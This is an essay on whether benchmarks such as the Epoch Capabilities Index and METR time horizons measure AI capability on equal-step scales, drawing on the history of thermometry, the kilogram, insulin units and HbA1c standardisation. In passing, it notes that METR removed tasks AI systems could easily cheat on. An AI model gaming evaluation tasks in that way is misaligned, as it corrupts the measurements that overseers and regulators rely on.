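Detecting such a change requires comparing the proxy with a measure of capability. Ivanov could estimate the drift at 6.9 points a year only because the models already had scores on the Epoch index. The case for moving the compute line from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ likewise depends on knowing that models below the old line are highly capable. A regulator can use a proxy to decide which models to examine first, but still needs a capability scale to decide where to set the proxy's line and when to move it.

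## Whether equal steps mean equal amounts of capability

A regulator who adjusts a compute threshold to keep pace with AI has to know how fast capability is rising. Measuring change per year requires a scale on which equal steps represent equal amounts of capability. If ten points near the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) represent less capability than ten points near the bottom, the index could rise steadily while real progress slowed.

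### The case that tests only rank

Sceptics accept that tests can usually rank AI systems. A model that solves more of a broad set of programming tasks than another is probably the better programmer. But they doubt that the results show how much better it is. A typist who manages 80 words a minute is twice as fast as one who manages 40, but not twice as good at office work, and nobody knows how to convert typing speed into skill at office work. On this view, all AI scores have the same problem. They rise with capability, but the same gain in score may reflect a larger gain in capability in some parts of the range than in others.

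Suppose a company releases a model every six months, and each has twice the time horizon of the one before. The table gives the same five results in three ways. The last column uses METR's curve with the slope of 0.7 from the earlier worked example.

| Model | Horizon in hours | Doublings since model A | Success on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| B | 2 | 1 | 62% |
| C | 4 | 2 | 73% |
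| D | 8 | 3 | 81% |
| E | 16 | 4 | 87% |

Progress accelerates when measured in hours, with gains of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours. It is steady when measured in doublings, and it slows when measured in success rates, with gains of 12, 11, 8 and 6 percentage points. The models are in the same order in all three columns, and anyone can calculate one column from another. The straight line on METR's chart of doublings therefore doesn't show that each doubling adds the same amount of capability.

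Treating hours as equal steps has the odd consequence that one update can count for more than everything AI developers had achieved before it. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours, and Opus 4.6, released three months later, had one of about 12. The gain of seven hours is larger than Opus 4.5's entire horizon. If doublings are the equal steps instead, the update is worth about 1.3 steps, compared with 13 between GPT-2's two seconds and Opus 4.5's five hours. That seems more sensible, but the judgment depends on already having an opinion about how much the models improved.

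Successive doublings of an AI's time horizon may not represent equal gains in capability. METR accepts in its January note that an AI able to do everything people can do would have an infinite time horizon, since no task would be too long for it. If a finite improvement is enough to produce such an AI, that improvement must contain infinitely many doublings, so later doublings must represent smaller gains than earlier ones. Forecasts depend heavily on how quickly those gains shrink. In the timelines model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changing this assumption alone can move the predicted arrival of the first automated coder between 2028 and 2050, and there is little data to settle which assumption is right.

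ECI gets its step size from the logistic curve. On that curve, a rise from 50 to 88 percent on a benchmark and a rise from 88 to 98 percent are almost equal gains in ability. A straight line fitted Ho and colleagues' scores about as well, and on that line the second gain is only about a quarter of the first. Using many overlapping benchmarks reduces the problem, because most models score near the middle of the range on at least some of them. But the size of a step still depends partly on an assumption that we can't test with the scores.

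The choice of tests can distort the scale too. People design new benchmarks to tell current models apart. If the new ones spread models out more than the old ones, measured progress can speed up even if the models are improving at a steady rate. The index began rising faster in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, but testers were also adding many benchmarks of multi-step reasoning around then. ECI's formula corrects for differences between benchmarks only if they all follow curves of the same basic shape. Sceptics give little weight to the agreement between ECI and METR's horizons, because the same change in testing could have distorted both.

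### How temperature got its degrees

For most of history, people could tell that one thing was hotter than another but not by how much. The philosopher Hasok Chang traced how this changed in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Granados Mateo summarises its main argument in *How scientists made temperature measurable*.

Galileo's thermoscope of the 1590s had a bulb of air above a thin tube of water. When the air warmed, it expanded and pushed the water down. The device could rank temperatures, though a change in the weather also moved the water, because the tube was open to the air. Instrument makers then sealed the tube and added markings, which required reference temperatures. *Evolution of temperature measurement* (Machin, 2024) lists snow, the hottest day in Florence, melting butter and a deep cellar under the Paris Observatory among their choices. A thermometer from 1754, now in Utrecht,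 has 18 different scales.

Even the boiling point of water, which seemed a safer reference, was uncertain. When the Royal Society in London appointed a committee to standardize thermometers in 1776, the boiling points marked on even the best ones differed by several degrees Fahrenheit. Differences in air pressure explained part of this, but the way the water boiled also seemed to matter. Jean-André De Luc, a natural philosopher from Geneva, spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the dissolved air. The water then reached 112.2°C at normal pressure before it boiled explosively.

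Experimenters eventually got a reliable reference by measuring the temperature of the steam instead of the water, in suitable vessels and at standard pressure. They only had to find conditions that gave the same result every time, which they could do without a theory of heat.

Two fixed points don't determine how to measure the temperatures between them. Suppose someone marks 0 and 100 on a mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer, then divides the length between the marks on each into 100 equal parts. The two can disagree at 50, because mercury and alcohol expand differently as they warm. To find out which liquid expands evenly, one would need a thermometer already known to have equal degrees. The sceptics raise the same problem for AI scales, where checking that equal steps mean equal amounts of capability would require a scale already known to have equal steps.

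In the 1840s the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault tested whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass differed by more than 5°C at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3°C of one another. According to Machin, thermometers filled with other gases, such as hydrogen, also gave the same temperatures. Since a body can't have two temperatures at once, this agreement was a good reason to prefer air thermometers to mercury ones. It didn't prove that air thermometers were right, because instruments can share an error.

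William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, worked with Regnault in 1845 and then looked for a scale that didn't depend on any particular substance. He based it on Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines. An ideal engine takes heat from a hot body, turns some of it into work and passes the rest to a cold body. According to the theory, the proportions depend only on the two temperatures, whatever the engine is made of. On Kelvin's final scale, the two temperatures have the same ratio as the two amounts of heat. If an ideal engine takes in 400 joules and passes on 300, and the cold body is at 300 kelvins, the hot body is at 400 kelvins.

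Even this theory allowed more than one scale. On Thomson's first scale, a fixed quantity of heat produced the same work for each degree it fell. He revised the scale after James Joule's experiments on turning work into heat. In modern terms, the first scale is the logarithm of the second, so the steps from 100 to 200 kelvins and from 200 to 400 kelvins are equal on the first scale but not on the second. Both scales put temperatures in the same order. The theory's contribution was to specify what was equal about the steps on each.

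Scientists therefore had temperature rankings, fixed points and Regnault's test before they had an adequate theory of heat, but they needed the theory to justify equal steps and a true zero. Thomson and Joule then had to connect the theoretical scale to real gases, which only approximate ideal ones. Gas thermometers are still too slow for ordinary use; one at Britain's National Physical Laboratory can take a week to measure a single temperature. Practical thermometry instead relies on agreed international scales, the first of which dates from 1927.

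Chang calls this kind of progress *epistemic iteration*. Scientists start with an imperfect standard, use it to learn enough to correct it, and continue with the corrected version. The French physicist Claude Pouillet, for example, estimated the freezing point of mercury with an air thermometer, a thermocouple and several alcohol thermometers. None of these instruments was beyond doubt, but their results converged at around −40°C.

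### Regnault's test for AI

AI researchers can already rank models and have some reference points, such as the two models that anchor ECI. They can also use Regnault's test without a theory of intelligence. Two interval scales of the same quantity may have different zeros and units, but they must give the same ratio between any two gaps. Hernández-Orallo's comparison of reference machines for the C-test was a small check of this kind. Researchers can do a rougher check with ECI, because Anthropic has its own version of the index.

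| Model | Public index | Anthropic's version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | 130 |
| o1 | 143 | 142.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 179.4 |

The two versions agree closely on the older models but diverge on the newer ones. On the public index, the gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2 is about 60 percent as large as the gap between o1 and Fable 5. On Anthropic's version it is 35 percent as large, and changing the zero or unit of either scale cannot remove that difference.

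This is a demanding test because the two versions use different benchmarks and Epoch calculated the public scores for the two Fable models two months apart. Still, the versions disagree most at the high end, as Regnault's mercury thermometers did. The newest models, which regulators most want to measure, are at the high end of the AI scales.

AI still lacks an equivalent of Kelvin's theory. One candidate is the idea behind the title of *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the outside analysis of METR's data. Suppose an AI system has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of human work that a task represents. Its success rate then halves each time the task gets longer by one time horizon:

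p = (1/2)^(t/h)

As before, p is the probability of success, t is the time people need and h is the 50 percent horizon. If this formula were correct, doubling the horizon would always mean halving the rate of fatal mistakes, so equal steps would mean equal proportional reductions in that rate. The formula also predicts that the 80 percent horizon is 0.32 times the 50 percent horizon, or about a third as long. METR's 80 percent horizons were a quarter to a sixth as long, so the simplest version of the theory doesn't quite fit. But the field needs theories that test results can contradict if it is to do more than choose a convenient curve.

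### From human time to difficulty for AI

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, tested this on the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. They replaced the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve f:

p = σ(α − βf(log₂ t))

Here α reflects the system's ability, and β sets how steeply success falls with difficulty. The curve f converts human time into difficulty for AI. It is the same for every system and may bend, but it can't decrease. If f is a straight line, this is METR's formula with a single slope for all systems.

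The fitted curve is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one and going from 30 minutes to 5 hours are both tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart, but the first requires a much smaller improvement.

A fuller version of the model also gives each task its own difficulty, which is the value of f for the task's length plus two adjustments, one shared by its family of similar tasks and one for the task itself. The adjustments account for some half-hour tasks being much harder for AI than others.

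The fuller model also accounts for the tendency of repeated runs to turn out the same way. If runs were independent, as METR's formula assumes, a system's attempts at a task would all succeed or all fail in about 60 percent of cases, but this happened in 83 percent. Repeated runs on the same task therefore add less information than independent runs would, so the model gives them less weight.

A more flexible curve always fits the data used to draw it at least as well as a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian therefore tested their models on tasks left out of the fitting. They divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted the models to four groups and predicted the results for the fifth, then repeated this for each group. Both of their models beat the straight-line version on all 12 measures they used to score the predictions.

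Most of the improvement was for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the generation of GPT-4. For most individual systems, the data couldn't clearly separate the methods, and for the strongest systems the methods gave nearly the same curves. The correction therefore changes estimates of past AI progress more than the figures for today's leading models.

How difficulty rises with task length could matter again for longer tasks. The longest of METR's 228 tasks was about 30 hours, and difficulty may not keep rising in a straight line beyond that. If the curve is flat between 40 and 160 hours, models could go from a one-week horizon to almost one month with little improvement. If it is steep there, they could stay at one week for a long time while still improving.

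### What the validity checks cover

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what people say it measures. Nguyen and Fithian break it down into five questions for time horizons and similar measures:

1. Do the tasks represent the real work that people care about?
2. Can one ability number for each system and one difficulty number for each task explain the results?
3. Does human time mean the same thing on every task, and has the tester measured it well?
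4. Does human time predict how hard a task is for AI?
5. Do equal ratios of human time mean the same thing at every length?

Their analysis assumes that the answers to questions 1 to 3 are yes, although most critics of METR's measure concentrate on those questions. On question 4, the time humans take on a task predicts its difficulty well across the whole suite, but poorly for tasks that take between 2 and 30 minutes. Suppose system A has a 3-minute horizon and system B has a 30-minute one. B's horizon is ten times as long, but its success rate is only slightly higher than A's on both 3-minute and 30-minute tasks. So the answer to question 5 is no, at least for that part of the scale.

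They recommend reading time horizons alongside two charts. One plots each task's estimated difficulty for AI against the time people need, to show where the curve flattens. The other shows how likely each system is to complete tasks of several fixed lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours. Where the lines for different lengths bunch together, task length is a poor guide to what the system can do.

The analysis also raises a question about what METR's published time horizons measure. Nguyen and Fithian compared them with the ability numbers from their fuller model, which are not converted into time. Once they adjusted the zero and the unit, the abilities accounted for 99.6 percent of the variation in the logarithms of METR's horizons. This match was visibly closer than the one between METR's horizons and Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons.

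METR may therefore have built a good ability scale and labelled part of it with the wrong times. Equal steps in ability have a clear meaning in this model, because each step multiplies the odds of success on any given task by the same factor. But these steps are harder to understand than METR's unit, hours of human work, and equal steps in the odds on METR's tasks may not be equal steps in capability at other work.

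### How far one number covers different work

A single temperature scale works for water, iron and air because bodies left in contact eventually reach the same temperature. Nothing similar links an AI system's ability at programming to its ability at other work.

In a follow-up to its original study, METR found that horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models saw poorly. At that ratio, a model with a two-hour horizon for software would have a horizon of 72 seconds to three minutes for visual computer use. In the same note, METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

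In some kinds of work, a time horizon may not mean much. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR found only a weak relation between human time and AI success on tasks about understanding videos, and that Mertens and colleagues found the same in 2026 for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. OpenAI got a similar result on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs. A job's price should roughly reflect the hours an engineer needs, but it didn't correlate with the models' success. In January 2026, one of the original METR study's main authors still didn't know why.

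The November tests by Kinniment and colleagues at METR included work that depends on judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR did rate newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" for designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Those labels form an ordinal scale, so they show improvement, but nobody can say whether it was larger or smaller than the improvement from a 5-hour horizon to a 27-hour one.

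Part of the gap may come from how developers train models. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, as it can on METR's standard tasks. Models may therefore improve faster on those tasks than on work that is harder to check. Matt Putz of METR expects trends in the harder-to-check work to remain difficult to establish.

OpenAI's reports show a similar contrast. In September, *Research acceleration* (2026) described an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November, a second report, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, looked at where OpenAI's agents still performed unevenly. The agents did worse on tasks set by employees than on METR's original suite. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), they completed 46 percent of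 research tasks lasting two to four hours without help. They passed 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex programming tasks for inference (running trained models).

OpenAI's 46 percent looks very low next to METR's horizons of up to 27 hours. With a slope of 0.7, a system with a 27-hour horizon should succeed at 82 percent of three-hour tasks. But METR measures tasks by how long they take capable newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own staff to make the same repairs. If OpenAI measures them by how long they take employees who know the code, a three-hour task could take a newcomer between 15 and 54 hours. The same curve then predicts success rates between 60 and 38 percent, a range that includes OpenAI's result. This comparison is rough, but it shows that two organisations can both report in hours but use different units.

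In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares internal company data with METR horizons estimated from ECI scores and finds a larger gap. At 80 percent success, the estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Familiarity with the code probably can't explain the whole gap, though some of it may come from estimating the METR horizons instead of measuring them.

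Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. If the two measures differed only by a constant factor, they would grow at the same rate. The slower growth suggests that METR's doublings don't carry over to the work of an AI company, although four months is a short period to judge a trend by.

### What each side should concede

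Defenders of the current measures should stop inferring how capability grows from the shape of a chart. The exponential growth in time horizons is an important finding about software tasks, but it doesn't show that capability grows exponentially. The stable doubling time in ErnestScribbler's analysis doesn't show that each doubling adds the same amount of capability, either. Epoch's view that a ten-point difference is equally impressive anywhere on ECI is also unproven; it is an assumption. Anyone who quotes a horizon should name the kind of work, since switching from software to visual computer use can affect the horizon more than several years of progress do.

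Many useful statements about AI capability don't need a scale with equal steps. For example, "This system completes half of the software tasks that take a skilled newcomer 12 hours" is a claim about tasks. Another laboratory can check it without settling whether equal steps mean equal amounts of capability, and it remains true if someone plots it on a different scale.

They should also accept some claims about acceleration. A smooth change of scale can bend a straight line into a curve, but it can't create a sudden corner. When reasoning models arrived, the yearly rise in the best ECI score went from about 6 points to about 14. The best models just before and just after the change had nearly the same score, so stretching or squeezing the scale there would alter both speeds by the same factor. Progress therefore became about 2.3 times as fast at that point on any smooth rescaling of ECI.

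Sceptics can reply that the index itself has a kink at that level, because testers were switching to different benchmarks. Researchers could check this by running models from both sides of the change on the old and new benchmarks, then comparing the gaps between the models' scores on each. They wouldn't need a theory of intelligence, just as Regnault didn't need a theory of heat to find that mercury thermometers gave inconsistent readings.

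## Whether results can be traced to a common reference

Testers can compare old and new benchmarks only if they can still run the older models and the tests have stayed the same. Until 2019, metrologists had a similar worry about the kilogram, because its reference was a piece of metal that could change.

### The metal kilogram

In 1889 the members of the Metre Convention agreed that one cylinder of platinum and iridium was the kilogram. The BIPM locked it in a vault outside Paris with some official copies, and other copies went to national laboratories.

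Handling wears metal away, so the BIPM took the cylinder out only a few times in its first hundred years. When it compared the cylinder with the copies around 1990, most of the copies had become heavier relative to it, typically by about 50 micrograms over the century, roughly the weight of a fingerprint. Nobody could tell whether the copies had gained mass or the original had lost some. The original was one kilogram by definition, so if it had lost 50 micrograms, then by definition everything else had become heavier. All the cylinders were also made of the same alloy and were stored and cleaned in similar ways, so they might have drifted together, which comparing them with each other could not reveal.

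Metrologists wanted to fix the value of the Planck constant, which relates the energy of light to its frequency, and derive the kilogram from it, because a constant of nature doesn't wear out. They first had to measure the constant in terms of the old kilogram, precisely enough for the new unit to be the same size. One method used Kibble balances, and the other counted the atoms in a one-kilogram sphere of nearly pure silicon-28, about 2.15 × 10²⁵ of them, by measuring the sphere's volume and the spacing between atoms. The two methods have few sources of error in common, so they were unlikely to give the same wrong answer.

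The international committee responsible for mass set conditions in advance. At least three independent experiments, covering both methods, had to give consistent values with uncertainties of no more than 50 parts in a billion, and at least one had to have an uncertainty of no more than 20 parts in a billion. For a kilogram, 50 parts in a billion is 50 micrograms, the same size as the drift.

Around 2011, the results failed this test. The value from the silicon spheres and the one from NIST's balance differed by about 175 parts in a billion, several times what their stated uncertainties could explain. The metrologists looked for errors rather than averaging the two values and going ahead. NIST built a new balance, and by 2017 the results were close enough. The General Conference approved the change in November 2018, and it took effect the following May. No shop had to adjust its scales, because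 the independent methods had agreed on the size of the old unit before it was replaced.

### Units for medicines

No known constant of nature could define a unit of AI capability. Medicine is a closer parallel than physics, because doctors have long needed units for substances they could measure only by their effects.

In the early 1920s, manufacturers extracted insulin from animal pancreases, and a milligram from one batch could be far stronger than a milligram from another. Researchers measured a batch's strength by injecting rabbits with it and seeing how far their blood sugar fell. But rabbits react differently depending on breed, diet and health, so a unit based on rabbits in Toronto might not match one based on rabbits in London.

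In 1925 the League of Nations' health organisation adopted a dry insulin powder as the standard and declared that each milligram contained eight units. A laboratory could then inject some rabbits with the standard and others with its own product on the same day. Unusually sensitive rabbits would react more strongly to both, so the comparison would still be fair.

The World Health Organization (WHO) now runs this system of International Units for vaccines, hormones, antibodies and other biological substances. A laboratory fills thousands of glass ampoules from one batch of material and usually freeze-dries the contents. Laboratories in several countries test the material, and a WHO committee then assigns a number of units to each ampoule. For a substance's first standard, that number is arbitrary. A unit of insulin can't be compared with a unit of vitamin D, but every laboratory that measures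 insulin uses the same unit.

Before the ampoules of a standard run out, laboratories test a new batch alongside the old one, and WHO gives the new batch a value in the existing units. The second insulin standard, in 1935, was much purer than the first, so each milligram contained 22 units instead of eight, but patients still needed the same number of units a day.

The system can also work quickly. In December 2020, within a year of the start of the pandemic, WHO adopted a standard for antibodies against the virus that causes COVID-19, made of pooled plasma from people who had recovered. Demand was so high that WHO had to replace it in 2022.

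### How a blood test became comparable

Doctors use a blood test called HbA1c to diagnose and monitor diabetes. It measures the share of a person's haemoglobin, the oxygen-carrying protein in red blood cells, that has glucose attached to it. Because red cells live for about four months, the result reflects average blood sugar over the previous two or three months.

A glycated haemoglobin (HbA1c) result of 6.5 percent is now a common threshold for diagnosing diabetes. In the early 1990s such a threshold would have made little sense, because different methods could give results several percentage points apart for the same blood. Some methods also counted haemoglobin with substances other than glucose attached, so the methods did not all measure the same quantity.

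In 1993 a large American trial showed that keeping HbA1c low reduced damage to patients' eyes, kidneys and nerves. Doctors could apply this finding only if their own laboratory's percentages were comparable with the trial's. An American standardisation programme therefore adopted the trial's method as its reference in 1996, although chemists knew it also counted some other substances. Reference laboratories kept the method running, and manufacturers compared their instruments' results with theirs. Doctors knew what the American percentages implied for a patient's health, even though the percentages included those other substances.

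The International Federation of Clinical Chemistry (IFCC) meanwhile defined the measurand exactly, as haemoglobin with glucose attached to a specific end of one of its protein chains. It prepared reference materials by mixing the pure glucose-carrying form with pure ordinary haemoglobin, and a network of laboratories began running a slow, expensive reference procedure.

The new results were lower, because the procedure counted nothing else. A patient at 6.5 percent on the American scale was at about 4.8 percent on the new one and might have mistaken the drop for an improvement. The IFCC therefore reports its results in different units, thousandths instead of hundredths, and a simple equation connects the two scales:

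American percentage = 0.0915 × IFCC value + 2.15

An IFCC value of 48 gives 6.5 percent. The two networks regularly measure the same blood samples to check that the equation still holds.

A reference material must also behave like the samples that people want to measure, a property that chemists call commutability. Suppose two instruments both correctly read 6.0 percent on a patient's fresh blood. On freeze-dried reference blood with an assigned value of 6.0, the first instrument also reads 6.0, but the second reads 6.6 because freeze-drying has changed the blood in a way that affects only the second method. A technician who then lowers the second instrument's readings by 0.6 will make it wrongly read 5.4 on the patient's blood, even though the calibration records will be in order.

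### From a published time horizon back to the people

METR's time horizons, such as its estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, also have a chain behind them. The last link is the calculation, which outsiders can check because METR publishes its code and data. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in the calculation. Until March 2026, an extra term made the fitted curves too shallow. Removing it lowered recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent, and METR recorded the correction on its public page.

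The next link back is the scaffold. METR chooses one for each model, and the options include general-purpose scaffolds and developers' own coding tools, such as Claude Code and Codex. Another laboratory might choose a different scaffold for the same model.

The tasks can also drift. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* points out that some of them depend on websites that change over time. If a site changes after METR has timed people on a task, AI systems face a different task from the one people did, while the recorded human time stays the same.

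The human times for long tasks are the weakest part of the chain that connects results to a common reference. The suite METR introduced in January 2026 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. The earlier suite had 14 such tasks, six with measured times.

For the other 26, METR relies on estimates, which can be several times too high or too low. This is like an inspector who has proper weights for light loads but asks an experienced grocer to estimate most of the heavy ones. METR can check its estimates on tasks that people have also completed, but people have completed few of the long ones.

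Timing more people would be expensive, since one attempt at a 20-hour task takes half a working week and may fail. Paying people for their hours may not be enough to get useful data. According to *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, METR gives little weight to its data on how reliably people complete tasks, because the participants had poor incentives to finish the long ones.

The chain ends with the people METR hires. Its contractors for software tasks had more experience than those for machine learning or cybersecurity, so an hour on the scale can mean an hour of work by a somewhat more or less experienced person, depending on the task. According to *WeirdML Time Horizons*, people could also use AI assistance on the machine-learning research problems, which come from a set called RE-Bench. As AI assistants improve, people who use them will finish sooner, and newly timed tasks will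 appear shorter than equally hard tasks that METR timed earlier. The IFCC defined its measurand in enough detail to specify the position of a glucose molecule. An equivalent definition for time horizons would specify the worker's experience, tools, pay and familiarity with the project, so that another laboratory could recruit comparable people.

A complete chain still wouldn't show that the suite is commutable. METR found that AI systems do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program marks it, so success on automatically marked tasks may not carry over to work that needs a person's approval.

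A few tasks can also suit one model unusually well. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 25 percent success on four of the RE-Bench problems, which ask for improvements such as faster code, while Opus 4.6 averaged about 97 percent. Without the public part of the suite, which includes these problems, Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 12 hours to just over seven, while most models' horizons change by 5 to 10 percent. METR considers the scores legitimate and notes that Opus 4.6 is especially good at this kind of problem. If so, the 12-hour figure reflects a real strength but may overstate how well the model would do on other long tasks.

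### Replacing the task suite

In January 2026 METR replaced its reference, much as WHO replaces a batch of insulin. It added 73 tasks to the 170 in its old suite and removed 15, which left 228. It also revised 53 of the tasks it kept, changing the definition, the human time or both. Most of the removals and revisions dealt with tasks that had confusing instructions or faulty marking, or that AI systems could easily cheat on. METR then estimated new horizons for 14 models. These are some of the results, in minutes:

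| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The measured distances between the same models changed with the suite. On the old suite, GPT-5's horizon was 16 times as long as that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4, or four doublings. On the new suite it was 59 times as long, or nearly six doublings. A law covering models with horizons above 200 minutes would have left GPT-5 out in December and included it in January.

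The older models moved down and the newer ones up, so the trend became steeper. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 to 89 for those released since 2024. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but METR had not retested any model from before 2023 and used the old figures for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

The new doubling times are within the error range METR had stated for the old ones. That range allows for a completely new set of tasks, but most of the tasks in the new suite came from the old one, so the agreement is less reassuring than it would be with entirely new tasks.

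METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. It calls the new suite an improvement worth a slight change in "the quantity being estimated". In metrological terms, the measurand changed, as it did with HbA1c. But for HbA1c, the two networks could publish one equation that converts almost any patient's result. METR's figures don't suggest such an equation. A single conversion factor can't work when some horizons rise and others fall, and even among the newer models the changes range from 7 to 55 percent.

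METR published the old and new figures side by side and explained the differences, which is much of what a good replacement requires. But the new suite didn't last long, and the horizons of up to 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November come from even newer and harder tasks. To compare those horizons with Opus 4.6's 12 hours, we would need to know how the same models score on both sets.

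### Two test systems in one laboratory

METR also changed the software that runs its tests. It had used Vivaria, which it built in 2023, and it moved to Inspect, an open-source system from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). To find out how much the change mattered, it ran five models on the old tasks in both systems. The horizons are again in minutes:

| Model | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
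| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 |

The models are in the same order in both columns, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon is 1.3 times as long as o3's in Vivaria and 2.1 times as long in Inspect. Some of this difference is due to chance, since scores vary from run to run. But GPT-4o and o3 solved significantly more tasks in Vivaria, and METR concludes that these two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, which includes the wording of the instructions.

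On the new suite, METR compared three models in both systems and found almost no difference. GPT-4o had a horizon of 6 minutes in Vivaria and 5 in Inspect, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 56 and 57, and o3 had 116 and 119. The software change therefore explains little of what happened in January, which came mostly from the tasks and from chance.

This was a careful test of one link in the chain. The same organisation ran both systems, with the same tasks and human times, so an error in any of those would have affected both columns equally.

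### A second laboratory

No other laboratory has repeated METR's measurement from the beginning. Nguyen and Fithian and ErnestScribbler have reanalysed METR's data, which is valuable but can't show whether METR's contractors were unusually slow or its tasks unusually well suited to AI. Reanalysis is like recalculating the results of one Kibble balance, whereas the new definition of the kilogram was finally justified by agreement between balances and silicon spheres.

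The WeirdML benchmark comes closest to a second measurement. It has its own tasks and time horizons, and a single curve fits its results well for models from June 2023 to February 2026. But its human times are a language model's estimates of how long a median AI researcher would take without AI assistance. *WeirdML Time Horizons* acknowledges that these baselines are not directly comparable with METR's, so a difference between the two horizons for the same model could come from the kind of worker assumed, the tasks or both.

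A proper comparison would begin with a written specification. A second laboratory would write its own tasks to that specification, hire and time its own people, and test some of the same models as METR. Suppose METR gives three models horizons of 1, 4 and 16 hours. If the second laboratory gets 1.5, 6 and 24 hours, its results are all 1.5 times METR's, and dividing by 1.5 puts them on METR's scale. If it gets 1.5, 4 and 9 hours, no single factor converts its results to METR's, and the two laboratories have to find out whether the difference comes from their tasks, people or scaffolds.

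Depending on one laboratory is also a practical problem, because a regulator can't apply a limit in hours to a model that nobody has measured. METR has limited capacity and doesn't promise to test every important model. In mid-2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a time horizon.

### Keeping old models

Laboratories often repeatedly measure the same object, called a check standard, to see whether their procedure has drifted. If a weight that has read 100.00 grams for years suddenly reads 100.03, the balance has probably changed. An old AI model could serve as a check standard for capability tests. If its horizon rises when the tester changes the tasks or the software, the test has become easier for that model, because the model itself has not changed.

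METR's January revision relied on this kind of comparison but re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models METR had measured before. Of the other 19, some were too far behind the best models of their time to affect the trend, and the oldest would have needed major changes to the scaffold. Others were no longer publicly available. METR tested o1-preview and one version of GPT-4 on the new tasks shortly before OpenAI withdrew them.

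The Epoch Capabilities Index depends even more on old models, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 anchor its scale. Once a developer withdraws one of them, outsiders can't run it on new benchmarks. The model's old scores still anchor the scale, but only through benchmarks that were already in use.

A model is in one respect a better reference than a metal cylinder, because its parameters are numbers that anyone with the file can copy exactly and store for decades without wear. METR has already measured several models with downloadable parameters, including DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 Thinking and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. But the software and hardware that run the file can change, and METR has to look for a provider that runs such models stably and correctly. A laboratory that wants a dependable check standard would therefore need to preserve the software and hardware as well as the file.

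Retesting old models also checks only part of the scale. A model with a one-hour horizon can be used to show that tasks of around an hour have become easier, but it fails nearly all 20-hour tasks both before and after any change. Regulators would therefore need developers to keep some of their strongest models available to approved testers after withdrawing them from sale.

### What public institutes have begun

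Governments have started to compare their testing methods. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes was founded in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In its pilot exercise, the network tested one model on two platforms, Inspect and Moonshot. The members documented their methods, debugged the code together and discussed how differences in method affected the results. They presented their findings as lessons for future tests, not as a measurement of the model.

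Two more exercises followed in 2025, both led by Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes one that tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The same department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes the other, which tested agents on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity.

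These exercises resemble the early stage of metrology when laboratories find out why they disagree. The comparisons behind the kilogram go further. Each participant measures the same quantity independently and states its uncertainty, and the BIPM publishes how far each result is from the agreed value. An AI version could give every institute the same model and written specification, then publish each result under the institute's name.

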